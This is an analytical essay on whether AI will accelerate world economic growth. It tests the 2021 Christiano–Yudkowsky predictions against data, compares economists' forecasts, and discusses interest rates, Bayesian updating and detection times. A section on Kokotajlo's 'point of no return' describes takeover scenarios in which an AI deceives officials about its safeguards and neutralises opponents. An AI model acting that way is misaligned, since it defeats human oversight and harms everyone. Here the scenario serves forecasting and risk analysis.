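With λ at 2.8, the overall multiple is 1.3 if *s* is about 0.36. Writing code would then be a little over a third of the work of releasing software, and the rest would include deciding what to build, testing and fixing bugs. Unlimited coding speed would raise releases by only 56 percent until AI improved at the other tasks. This estimate is fitted to two numbers, one of them an upper figure, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't confirm it.

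The formula does not cover downloads. Perhaps the additional releases are minor updates or apps that few people want. People also spend limited time on new software, so more of it may compete for the same users. In either case, 180 percent more code has produced much less than 30 percent more value.

Unreliability also limits the gains. In tests by METR, OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 succeeded half the time on tasks that take people 2 hours and 17 minutes, and 80 percent of the time on tasks that take them 26 minutes. Firms have to check the results and fix the failures, and real tasks are messier than test problems. Later models handle much longer tasks, so this limit is loosening.

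### The 2021 predictions

In their 2021 conversations, Christiano and Yudkowsky made several statements that five years of data can now test.

| Prediction | Outcome by late 2026 | Did the two disagree? |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano: AI investment keeps rising steeply, eventually into the trillions | Hundreds of billions a year, and still rising steeply | Yes, about trillions |
| Christiano: coding assistants earn substantial revenue | Correct | No |
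| Christiano: Nvidia falls in relative terms | Wrong | Not a consequence of either view |
| Yudkowsky: bureaucracy keeps AI from raising output much | Output is on trend, but the cause is uncertain | Yes, about the years just before the transition |

Christiano's predictions have done best on investment, which has clearly grown. The $725 billion planned for 2026 is mostly for buildings and machines, though, so it isn't directly comparable with the $10 billion of yearly research spending he started from. The growth has also been too gradual to meet his condition for moving towards Yudkowsky's view, which was a tenfold rise in cumulative research spending within a year. The four large companies spent roughly $900 billion on buildings and equipment in 2022–2025, so even their record plans for 2026 would less than double the cumulative total.

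Coding assistants quickly became a large business. Cursor, a code editor built around AI, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in late 2025, and Anthropic said its coding tool, Claude Code, was above $2.5 billion in early 2026. Yudkowsky had named coding tools as one of the lightly regulated businesses where income could jump, so their success doesn't favour either view.

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, did the opposite of what Christiano forecast. Its quarterly revenue rose from $6.5 billion in mid-2021 to $96.2 billion in mid-2026 (Fortune, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*, 2026). Its market value was less than a third of Alphabet's in 2021 and overtook Alphabet's in 2024. The mistake is awkward for Christiano because he generally expects competition to wear down a single firm's lead. But the pace of world growth doesn't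 depend on which firms profit from AI.

Yudkowsky can cite five years in which AI improved enormously without a similar improvement in output. His explanation, that regulation holds growth back, is harder to confirm. Regulation certainly slows AI in medicine and transport, but software has almost no such barriers, and the results there still show a large gap between work done and value produced. Weak links and the time firms need to reorganise would also keep growth on trend.

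The revenue figures are some evidence against his prediction. He had expected regulation and general sluggishness to stop anyone from coming out of nowhere with an AI that earned a fortune. Anthropic, founded in 2021, was taking in more than $65 billion a year by July 2026. Sluggish customers did not stop it, although "out of nowhere" is a stretch because it had years of growing sales and large outside investors by then.

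AI revenue has not yet exceeded the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that Yudkowsky allowed for. OpenAI and Anthropic would have to grow roughly tenfold to reach $1 trillion a year, the low end of the range he thought his model ruled out.

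## Forecasts by economists, survey panels and markets

Most published estimates of AI's effect on growth are too small to push world growth out of its ordinary range. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compiles 14 of them, and the first ten rows of the table come from that list. The later rows come from Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, a survey by Karger and colleagues, and *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), which measured how much AI helps consultants, analysts and managers.

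| Forecast | Published | Horizon | Added growth, points a year | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | March 2023 | Ten years after wide adoption | 1.5 (US labour productivity) | Share of work AI could do |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | May 2023 | 20 years | 2.8 for ten years, then 1 | Assumed gains in office work and innovation |
| Korinek and Suh | March 2024 | Full automation within 20 years | About 16 | Growth model |
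| Acemoglu | April 2024 | Ten years | 0.07 (total factor productivity) | Cost savings by task |
| Bank for International Settlements | May 2024 | Ten years | 2.5 | Model of linked industries |
| Aghion and Bunel | June 2024 | Ten years | 0.7–1.3 | Past technologies, and savings by task |
| Epoch AI's GATE model | March 2025 | By 2035 | About 27 | Growth model |
| IMF economists, for Europe | April 2025 | Five years | 0.2 | Acemoglu's method |
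| OECD, for the US and UK | June 2025 | Ten years | 0.4–1.3 (labour productivity) | Savings by task, and linked industries |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model | September 2025 | To 2035 | 0.15 | Savings by task |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | December 2025 | Ten years | 1.8 | Acemoglu's method with experimental data |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow scenario | March 2026 | To 2075 | Up to 0.5 | Growth model with weak links |
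| Karger and colleagues, economists | March 2026 | 2025–2029 | 1.3 (rapid AI progress compared with slow) | Survey |

The figures aren't strictly comparable. Aghion and Bunel, for example, multiply gains in total factor productivity by about 1.5 to get gains in labour productivity. Cunningham lists 18 percent for Korinek and Suh, and 30 percent for GATE, but these are total growth rates, so the added growth is two or three points lower. Goldman Sachs also estimated that AI could raise world output by 7 percent over ten years, or about 0.7 points a year.

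World growth is now a little over 3 percent, so an extra 1.5 points would bring it to about the pace of the post-war boom. Only Korinek and Suh's model and GATE produce growth of 10 percent or more. Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, has said he doesn't personally expect 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years.

### Why Acemoglu's estimate is so small

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, starts from a rule called Hulten's theorem. If a task makes up a small share of the economy and becomes cheaper, productivity rises by that share times the saving. He puts the share of tasks exposed to AI at 20 percent and expects firms to find it profitable to automate 23 percent of those within ten years. That leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. On each of them AI saves 27 percent of labour costs, and labour is 57 percent of the total cost:

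0.20 × 0.23 × 0.57 × 0.27 = 0.0071

Acemoglu estimates that AI will raise productivity by 0.71 percent over the decade, or 0.07 percent a year. He thinks even this may be too high, because early experiments used tasks that are easy to learn. His adjusted estimate for the decade is below 0.53 percent.

The result depends most on the assumption that firms will automate 23 percent of exposed tasks. If they automated all of them, the gain would be 3.1 percent, or about 0.3 points a year. Acemoglu took the 23 percent from a study of computer vision, which is a doubtful guide to language models and AI agents. The share of exposed tasks is also an early estimate, from 2023.

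Even with better numbers, Acemoglu's calculation would also leave out new products and faster research, because it covers only savings on existing work. It has no feedback loop in which higher output is invested in more machines. If AI did all human work at no cost, the formula would give a one-time gain of 57 percent, whereas the growth models in which machines replace workers would give lasting rapid growth. Acemoglu's method suits modest improvements to present jobs, but it can't test whether AI will cause explosive growth.

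*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* reran the calculation with much larger savings. In its experiments, workers with AI were 1.81 times as productive as those without it, and each year of progress in the models cut the time a task took by another 8 percent. Five years of such progress would raise the ratio to about 2.75. The resulting estimate is a 20 percent gain in economic productivity over ten years.

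That result seems too high. It matches 0.20 × 0.57 × 1.75, which treats a 175 percent rise in productivity as if it were a 175 percent cut in labour costs. The actual saving is 64 percent, because the work takes 36 percent as long as before. This correction lowers the gain to about 7 percent, or to 1.7 percent if firms automate only 23 percent of the exposed tasks.

The low estimates agree partly because they share inputs. IMF economists applied Acemoglu's method to Europe, as did a study for the European Central Bank. The Penn Wharton model also assumes that firms will automate 23 percent of exposed tasks. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) calls the existing estimates generally conservative because they rely on historical data in which AI mostly counts as ordinary information technology. Such data would not show the effect of a new cause of growth, just as Guyana's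 data from before it produced oil did not show the effect of oil.

### What survey respondents expect

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, ran the survey by Karger and colleagues from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 people working in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. Few of the 4,866 experts invited completed it, and only two of the economists were in the group classed as especially well known. Reweighting the economists' answers by experience and region made little difference.

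Respondents forecast the average annual growth of US GDP in 2025–2029 and in 2045–2049, giving 10th, 50th and 90th percentile estimates. They then repeated the forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can work in any home or factory. A capability counted only if AI could match people on cost and reliability, but respondents could assume that firms would be slow to adopt it.

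| Growth of US GDP, percent a year (median, with 10th–90th percentiles) | 2025–2029, all things considered | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 (1.0–4.0) | 3.3 (1.2–5.5) | 3.5 (1.0–7.0) |
| AI experts | 2.5 (1.2–4.4) | 3.7 (2.2–6.5) | 5.3 (2.3–9.3) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 (1.0–4.0) | 3.7 (2.0–6.0) | 4.0 (1.0–7.0) |
| General public | 2.4 (1.0–3.9) | 3.5 (2.0–6.0) | 4.5 (2.5–7.1) |

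The economists' forecast of 2.5 percent is optimistic, since eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with lie between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. But even if AI outperforms people at most tasks, the economists' median forecast is only about as high as American growth in the 1990s.

Some individuals expect much faster growth. A quarter of the AI experts gave a median forecast of at least 10 percent annual growth for 2045–2049 in the rapid scenario. In a second panel run by the institute in February 2026, a quarter of the AI experts gave a median of 11.1 percent or higher. Respondents also gave a high figure for growth they considered barely possible. For three-quarters of the AI experts in the second panel, that figure was at most 16.9 percent, below the 18.9 percent needed for a four-year doubling.

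The two periods in the question leave a gap from 2030 to 2044. Someone who expects output to explode in 2035 and level off by 2045 could still forecast 2.5 percent growth for both periods. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the historical figures on the screen may also have pulled answers towards past growth.

The survey is an even weaker test of Yudkowsky's claim, because a forecast of average growth can't properly represent a chance that everyone dies. He could give similar medians to the economists while expecting a completely different future. Some economists mentioned existential risk when explaining their forecasts, but only as one of several things that could lower growth.

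### Expecting capable AI without fast growth

Economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a 61 percent chance on average, and rapid progress alone 14 percent. Those who thought rapid progress more likely also forecast slightly higher growth, but their forecasts overlapped heavily with those of the other economists. The connection was also weak in the second panel. Its median economist gave rapid progress a 20 percent chance, twice the median in the first survey, but the median growth forecast for 2025–2029 was again 2.5 percent.

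Arithmetic explains most of this. The economists' median growth forecasts for the three scenarios were 2.0, 2.6 and 3.3 percent, so growth is only about one percentage point higher with rapid progress than in the other two. Raising the probability of rapid progress from 10 to 20 percent therefore adds about a tenth of a point to the overall forecast.

Karger and colleagues also split up the variance of the economists' forecasts for 2025–2029. Disagreement about which scenario will happen accounts for 0.3 percent, disagreement about growth within a scenario for 16 percent, and each person's own uncertainty for nearly all the rest. Cunningham has argued the opposite, that forecasters disagree about AI and largely agree about the economics. Both could be right about different people, because the split depends on how much growth respondents expect from rapid progress. Among people who expect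 it to bring 20 percent growth, disagreement about its probability would add a lot to the variance.

Economists who expected capable AI but ordinary growth most often cited slow and uneven adoption as the reason. Karger and colleagues report that these economists compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Respondents who forecast the highest growth expected AI to produce scientific breakthroughs large enough to outweigh these obstacles. Some of them doubted that American GDP would still be a useful measure, or that the United States would still exist.

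The slow-adoption argument is convincing for 2025–2029 but much less so for 2045–2049, at least 15 years after AI has matched people on cost and reliability at most tasks. People had to redesign factories to use electricity, whereas AI in the rapid scenario could do much of the redesign itself. A forecast of 3.5 percent that far ahead therefore depends on lasting obstacles, such as regulation or tasks that only people can do.

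### The odds of explosive growth

In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published by Asterisk magazine in June 2023, the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy estimated the probability of a much more extreme outcome, in which growth reaches at least ten times its average over the past century, which would be about 20 percent a year, and stays there for a decade or more. Assuming AI that could do most or all human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance at 65 percent and Clancy put it at 10 to 20 percent.

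Clancy argued that automation has long been compatible with steady growth. If firms automate 1 percent of research tasks each year and move the people this frees to the remaining tasks, that can be just enough to offset a 1 percent yearly rise in the work each task takes. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks", none decisive alone, to slow AI down.

Besiroglu replied that enough extra AI labour can make up for many bottlenecks. He estimated that if three-quarters of tasks were automated, having ten times as many digital workers would raise output as much as doubling all human labour. He thought stronger bottlenecks would make the explosion later and sharper, as in the weak-link example.

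Clancy mainly doubted the models themselves, which economists built to explain growth of around 2 percent a year. That is a fair reason to distrust a precise forecast of 20 percent growth, and an equally fair reason to distrust a confident forecast of 3.5 percent in a world where AI can do nearly everything. Besiroglu ended by calling any probability of explosive growth from 25 to 75 percent reasonable.

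Clancy was the sceptic in this debate, but he gave explosive growth a higher probability than most of the surveyed economists seem to. The median economist gave a 10 percent chance to growth above 7 percent in 2045–2049, even if AI progressed rapidly. The questions differ, however, because Clancy's covered explosive growth at any date.

### What interest rates might reveal

Survey respondents lose nothing by being wrong, so Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked at bond markets, first in a 2023 essay and later in the paper *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer, because they will need the money less, or if they expect to die soon. If people save less, borrowers must offer higher interest.

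Economists summarise this as

*r* ≈ ρ + γ*g* + δ

where *r* is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation, ρ is people's impatience, *g* is the expected growth of consumption per person and δ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The number γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. With ρ and γ both at 1 (ρ in percent), growth of 2 percent gives an interest rate of 3 percent. Growth of 30 percent would raise the rate to 31 percent, and a 10 percent yearly chance of catastrophe would raise it from 3 to 13.

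There is some evidence for both effects. Chow and his co-authors found that real rates tend to be higher where people expect faster growth. The economist Joel Slemrod found in the 1980s that Americans saved less when the threat of nuclear war seemed greater.

In early 2023 the American government paid about 1.5 percent after inflation on 30-year bonds. The three economists concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, safe or unsafe, within the next few decades. By late 2025 the yield had risen to about 2.5 percent. If fear of an AI catastrophe explained that whole rise, investors would have seen about a 26 percent chance of one within 30 years. But government deficits, central-bank policy and heavy borrowing to build data centres could also explain the rise.

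Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi found in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) that long-term yields typically fell after major AI releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple theory, this means investors became less confident of extreme growth or less afraid of extinction.

One objection is that AI could make people save more. Workers who expect machines to take their jobs have a reason to save, and people who expect investors to receive most of the gains have a reason to own more shares. Greater uncertainty also encourages saving. These effects lower interest rates, so rates could stay flat even if people hold strong but conflicting beliefs about AI.

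The other main objection is that a correct minority may be unable to move the market. An investor who expects extinction can bet on rising rates, but the bet pays off only if other investors come to agree before it happens. The investor could instead borrow and spend now, but lenders limit how much anyone can borrow. If most investors don't foresee the catastrophe, yields will look normal until it happens, just as Yudkowsky expects output to.

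Even a clear rise in yields would not show whether investors expected a growth explosion or extinction. Suppose they see a 20 percent chance that everyone will be dead in 30 years. A bond that pays $100 at that point is worth 20 percent less to them, and its yield rises by about 0.7 points. Now suppose they instead see a 20 percent chance of being ten times richer by then than they would otherwise be. With γ at 1, the $100 would be worth only a tenth as much to them in that case. The bond loses 18 percent of its value, and its yield again rises by about 0.7 points. Share prices might help separate the two, since only a boom would bring profits, but higher interest rates also reduce what future profits are worth today.

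### Yudkowsky's sentence as a scenario

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) plotted Yudkowsky's prediction and four other forecasts on a chart of world output per person to show how widely expectations vary. Output per person has grown by about 2.07 percent a year since 1950. Their main argument is that a society that pursues endless growth makes AI more dangerous.

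| Scenario | Based on | Growth of world output per person |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee | 15 percent in 2027, then 30 percent a year |
| Baseline AGI | Korinek and Suh | Rises steadily from 2.07 percent to 18 percent by 2045 |
| Widespread adoption | Goldman Sachs | 2.74 percent for ten years, then 2.07 percent |
| Modest growth | Acemoglu | 2.19 percent |
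| Human extinction | Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Same as baseline AGI to 2030, then output falls to zero in 2031 |

O'Neill and colleagues quote Yudkowsky's sentence about 5 percent growth, but their extinction scenario does not follow it. On the baseline AGI path, output per person is growing by 5 or 6 percent a year by 2030. With population growth added, world output would be growing by 6 or 7 percent a year after several years of acceleration. The scenario is closer to Christiano's boom with a catastrophe at the end, and the claim that growth stays on trend would have failed before the catastrophe.

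O'Neill and colleagues also added the year 2031, which isn't in Yudkowsky's sentence, and they don't explain why they chose it. It is close to 2032, the median date that forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave in April 2026 for the first general AI system. In 2020 the median was 2062.

A scenario closer to Yudkowsky's view would keep growth at 2.07 percent until the catastrophe. Output in 2030 would be about 0.6 percent below the modest-growth scenario, a gap smaller than the usual revisions to several years of output data. Before the catastrophe, Yudkowsky's forecast for output would be almost the same as Acemoglu's.

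## What a year of on-trend growth tells a forecaster

If world output grows by about 3 percent this year, that is what Yudkowsky would have predicted. Acemoglu would have predicted it too, and so would Christiano if the transition is still far away. An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it was more probable under the first. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

likelihood ratio = probability of the observation under hypothesis 1 / its probability under hypothesis 2

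To update on the observation, a forecaster multiplies their earlier odds by this ratio. A ratio of 1 changes nothing.

### Three ordinary years

Suppose that growth stays within its ordinary range in 95 percent of years if the flat-trend claim is true, with slumps and rebounds making up the rest. If growth instead rises gradually, suppose the figure is 80 percent, because the rise may already have begun. Both numbers are illustrative. One on-trend year then favors the flat-trend claim by a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.80, or 1.19, and three favor it by 1.67. After three such years, a forecaster who started with even odds would give the claim a probability of 1.67/2.67, or 63 percent.

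At this rate, it would take 18 on-trend years in a row to reach 95 percent, and further years would probably stop adding evidence long before that. Suppose a forecaster gives 50 percent to the flat-trend claim, 25 percent to a gradual boom that becomes visible within three years, and 25 percent to a gradual boom that is decades away. If we ignore ordinary noise, three on-trend years rule out the early boom, which raises the flat-trend claim to 67 percent and the late boom to 33 percent. More on-trend years leave these odds unchanged until the late boom is due. On-trend growth is therefore mainly evidence against an early boom, and hardly any evidence against gradual booms in general.

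Christiano himself thought a gradual boom needed time. He said in 2021 that his forecast would have been wrong if AI was already rebuilding the solar system in 2025. A transition within two or three years would leave little time for a long boom before it, whatever the growth rate was last year.

### Trend and hazard

The calculation so far covers only growth before the transition. Suppose that people who believe the flat-trend claim also expect a catastrophic transition with a hazard of 10 percent a year, meaning a 10 percent chance each year if it has not happened yet, while their rivals expect none for now. Under the claim, the probability of a year with on-trend growth and no catastrophe is 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855. The likelihood ratio falls to 1.07 for one year and 1.22 for three, so a forecaster who starts with even odds reaches 55 percent after three years instead of 63.

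If the hazard, the yearly chance of a sudden transition, is high enough, an ordinary year counts against the claim. The rival view's 80 percent chance of an ordinary year is 95 percent reduced by a 16 percent chance that the acceleration has become visible. If the hazard is also 16 percent, the two effects cancel and an ordinary year favors neither view. Someone who expects a sudden catastrophe very soon therefore can't treat every uneventful year as evidence for their view.

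One forecaster in this example gave the world a 27 percent chance of ending within three years, and the other gave it no chance. The world's survival is evidence for the second forecast, even though nobody would have been around to observe the alternative.

If the flat-trend claim is true, growth would be about 3 percent in the years before a catastrophe whether the hazard was 0.1 percent or 20 percent. A forecaster therefore cannot treat normal growth as evidence of either safety or danger.

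A forecaster can learn a little more about the hazard from the world's survival, but not much. With a constant hazard of 45 percent a year, the world would have had a 5 percent chance of lasting five years, so after the five years since the 2021 debate, a forecaster can reject only constant hazards above 45 percent. The hazard is also unlikely to be constant. The AI systems of 2021 were too weak to take over the world, so surviving them is almost no evidence about the systems of 2027. To estimate the hazard, a forecaster has to look at what AI systems can do and how well people control them.

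### Refutation without confirmation

One extraordinary year could change the odds more than many ordinary ones. Suppose a year of 10 percent growth clearly caused by AI has a 0.1 percent chance of occurring under the flat-trend claim and a 5 percent chance under a gradual rise. Such a year would favour the gradual rise by 50 to 1 and cut the probability of the flat-trend claim from 50 percent to about 2 percent. As evidence, it would outweigh about 23 on-trend years.

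Looking back after the transition and finding that growth had stayed on trend until then would support the claim more strongly than any single observation made beforehand. People will be able to make this check if the transition is a growth explosion, but not if it is a catastrophe that kills everyone.

Christiano found this frustrating. He told Yudkowsky that anyone who wants credit for foreseeing surprises has to say beforehand what they expect. In 2023 he complained that fast takeoff practically means "anything goes" until the end, so it should lose credit to a view that predicted the path AI actually took. His example supposes that people who expect a fast takeoff think the annual value of AI before takeoff could peak anywhere between $10 million and $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. Revenue of $1 billion then rules out the lowest two steps, which favours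 a slow takeoff by a factor of 3/2. Revenue of $100 billion rules out the lowest four and favours it by a factor of 3.

OpenAI and Anthropic together have now reached about $100 billion a year in revenue. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-third chance. Someone who started with that estimate and accepted his calculation would now put the chance at 14 percent.

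The AI researcher Steven Byrnes objected that Christiano had invented the range. He argued that someone can believe in a fast takeoff without forecasting how much money weaker AI will make, just as a physicist can accept the conservation of energy without being able to derive the half-life of tritium from it. He also thought it had long been obvious that AI could earn more than $1 billion, because translation alone was a $60 billion industry and computers could already do some of it. The choice of range matters a lot. If it starts at $10 billion, revenue of $100 billion uses up only one of its three steps, and the one-third chance falls to 25 percent instead of 14.

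Christiano answered that a belief about takeoff speed must imply some limit on how much weaker AI will change the world beforehand, since a takeoff is slow by definition if weaker AI transforms the world first. He allowed that all the evidence might arrive as AI grows from $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, but said that in that case people who expect a fast takeoff should say so.

Yudkowsky can fairly reply that he did roughly say so. He thought revenue of trillions of dollars a year was nearly ruled out, and revenue is still far below that. His forecast for world output was also more specific than Christiano's. He expected growth to stay on trend, whereas Christiano's view allows growth anywhere from 3 percent to 20 percent or more, depending on how close the transition is. By Christiano's own standard, Yudkowsky should get a little credit for each on-trend year, but only a little, since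 economists who expect nothing dramatic from AI made the same forecast.

### The bet on 10 percent growth

Christiano proposed a bet on this disagreement, that world output would grow by 10 percent in some year before the catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought 10 percent was slightly too low for him to feel sure of winning, and Christiano worried that growth might reach it too late to be helpful. They also considered betting on the income from Codex, OpenAI's coding model, with Christiano winning if it rose smoothly and Yudkowsky if it jumped. Yudkowsky objected that competition could keep income far below the value the tools produced.

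If Yudkowsky is right about the catastrophe, he can't collect his winnings, but Christiano could solve this by paying first. Yudkowsky already has such a bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, who paid him in advance and gets a larger sum back if the world has not ended by 2030. Suppose Christiano pays $100 now and Yudkowsky repays a larger amount if a year of 10 percent growth arrives. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky should accept any repayment below $1,000 if he thinks such a year has a 10 percent chance, and Christiano should want more than $167 if he thinks it has a 60 percent chance. A repayment of $400 would then suit both.

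The wording would also have to exclude rebounds, for example by measuring growth from the previous peak in real output. The 2021 rebound would then count as growth of only 3.3 percent. The bettors could also agree to use the figure published two years later, after most of the revisions.

Even a well-designed bet would test only the growth forecast. If AI progress stalled and growth stayed at 3 percent for the rest of the century, Yudkowsky would keep the $100 even though his main prediction had failed.

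### How long a change would take to detect

World growth varies so much from year to year that a small lasting increase would be hard to see. If yearly growth has a standard deviation of *s* and its average rises by *d* percentage points, the number of years needed to detect the rise is roughly

*n* = (2.487 × *s*/*d*)²

The number 2.487 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real rise and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. The table uses the standard deviation for 2000–2019, about 1.3 points, and rounds up to whole years. Its last column allows for the error in estimating the old average from only 20 years of data.

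| Lasting rise in growth, points | New average, percent | Years needed if the old average is certain | Years needed if it comes from 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.2 | 42 | No number is enough |
| 1 | 4.7 | 11 | 22 |
| 1.5 | 5.2 | 5 | 7 |
| 2 | 5.7 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 6.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 6.3 | 10.0 | 1 | 1 |

Most published forecasts put AI's effect at less than two percentage points of extra growth, so even if they are right, it could take several years or decades of world output data to confirm them. The true waiting times are probably longer than those in the table, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. If a quarter of one year's deviation carries over into the next, as Jones estimated for the United States, the 11 years in the third column become about 18.

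A forecaster could instead sound an alarm after a single fast year. Growth should exceed 5.8 percent by chance in only one year out of 20, but using that threshold for two decades would still carry a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold of 10 percent would have caused no false alarms since 1870.

Waiting for the stricter threshold leaves less time to react. When AI output adds to the output of the rest of the economy, world growth reaches 10 percent three years before the first one-year doubling if AI output triples every year, but only the year before if it grows tenfold every year. In the tenfold case, the doubling would already be under way when the IMF published its first full estimates for the 10 percent year, usually the following spring.

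Revisions matter less for a long comparison than for a single recent figure. If they add a random error of 0.3 points to each year, the waiting times in the third column rise by only about 5 percent. For 2025 alone, The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* reports Brynjolfsson's estimate that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent, nearly double the average of the previous ten years. He made this estimate after statisticians had revised employment growth downwards. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* gives an estimate of about 1.9 percent for the same year, based on output and total hours worked.

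The 0.8-point gap between those estimates is larger than many forecasts of AI's yearly contribution. The official figure was a little over 2 percent. Ma (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson, who co-founded an AI consulting firm, acknowledged that confirming a trend would take several more periods of strong growth.

### The point of no return

Even prompt and accurate statistics might come too late. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argued this in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He focused on the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could happen years before a catastrophe, for example when a company deploys a system it can no longer control.

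Kokotajlo's main argument is simple. Faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of advances in AI, but perhaps of different advances, and each would follow after its own delay. Anyone who expects the two to arrive together has to explain why the same abilities would cause both and why the delays would be similar. He gives several reasons why the point of no return might come first:

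- **Cost.** A government could afford a brilliant political adviser that cost $1 million a day to run, but nobody would replace ordinary office workers with a system at that price.
- **Speed.** It took Hernán Cortés two years to conquer Mexico. A company can easily need longer than that to design a product, build factories and win customers from established firms.
- **Weak opposition.** A dangerous AI might only have to convince officials that its safeguards work, which some respected experts would be telling them anyway.
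- **Secrecy.** Rival powers might keep their best systems to themselves, so the systems would add little to output.

He also notes that dozens of actors could already cause a global catastrophe, while none could speed up world growth.

Kokotajlo's historical analogy is the European conquest of much of the world. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and their ships dominated the oceans. The industrial revolution is usually dated to around 1760, and Kokotajlo thinks world growth picked up strongly only around 1850. People elsewhere had therefore lost most of their power to prevent European domination long before output accelerated. Christiano has described a slow takeoff as the industrial revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. At that pace, the 150 years from 1700 to 1850 would take 1.5 to 15 years.

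The analogy is suggestive but has serious weaknesses. Epidemics killed a large part of the population of the Americas, so the conquests there are poor evidence of what a small technological lead can achieve. On Davidson's figures, world growth had also been rising long before 1700. Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on such comparisons and says he takes seriously an objection Christiano raised to this one.

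Christiano was not convinced by the wider argument either. He told Kokotajlo that AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier products, so companies could deploy them and speed up growth in the months or years before much better systems arrived. This is plausible for software, which a company can update overnight, but less convincing for robots and factories, and world output can't double in four years without a lot of physical production.

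Kokotajlo accepts that growth might accelerate first, or at about the same time, but his argument still weakens the four-year test as a measure of safety. In one of his scenarios, an AI costs $10,000 an hour to think, or about $20 million for a normal working year. It is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy. Costs then fall gradually, and output doubles in four years before it first doubles in one, so the world passes Christiano's test even though people have already lost control.

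### Indicators that might move earlier

Some economic data should respond to AI before total output does. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, used a growth model to look for such data. By a singularity he meant growth above 20 percent a year. His model rests on the equation

output growth = α × (growth of capital + improvement in capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

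where α is capital's share of income. If machines can easily replace workers, α rises towards 1. Growth then depends almost entirely on machines, which higher output can pay for. In his simulation, machines improve by 10 percent a year while the number of workers stays constant. Growth takes about 70 years to take off, and it passes 20 percent when capital's share reaches about 80 percent.

Nordhaus derived six tests from this account. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses three of them in *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators that researchers update every month.

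| What Nordhaus looked for | His result | Does the Stanford lab use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machines easily replace labour | Ambiguous | No, hard to measure |
| Productivity growth is rising | Negative | Yes |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Yes |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | No, it could move either way |
| Information technology is a rising share of capital | Positive | Yes |
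| Official statistics miss rapid productivity growth | Negative | No, hard to measure |

Capital's share was rising by about half a percentage point a year in Nordhaus's recent data. At that pace it would reach 80 percent around 2100, so he concluded that the singularity was not near. *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Hanson's blog, says that four of the six predictions do not fit the data.

These results are good evidence that the transition Nordhaus modelled had not got far. They are much weaker evidence about AI that suddenly becomes able to improve itself, because machines in his model improve at the same rate throughout. Extending a slow trend in capital's share to 2100 also assumes that nothing will speed it up, but the forecaster is trying to find out whether something will.

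The Stanford lab has a more explicit rule for deciding whether an indicator has changed. Its researchers fit a trend to American data up to 2019, and then simulate how the indicator might have moved since then if it had stayed around its 2010 trend level. They call a reading mild evidence of a transformation if it is at or above the 80th percentile of the simulations, and strong evidence if it is at or above the 95th. In July 2026, six of the 12 indicators were neutral, four gave mild evidence and two gave strong evidence. Some of them should respond much earlier than others:

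| Indicator | When it should start to rise | Rating, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Real interest rates | When investors expect a boom or a catastrophe | Mild |
| Information-processing equipment as a share of all equipment | When companies build data centres | Mild |
| Electricity generation | When the data centres start running | Mild |
| Capital's share of income | When machines replace many workers | Strong |
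| Labour productivity | When firms have learned to use AI well | Neutral |
| Output growth | When AI is a large part of the economy | Neutral |

Six of the 12 indicators in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's tracker reach the 80th percentile. If the indicators were independent, two or three would do so by chance. But they overlap, and the lab's rule gives high ratings to trends that began before modern AI, such as the rise in capital's share, which is rated strong. Ratings can also depend on small differences. The July edition rates real interest rates mild and another edition rates them neutral, although both describe them in the same words. The researchers see no decisive evidence of a transformation so far.

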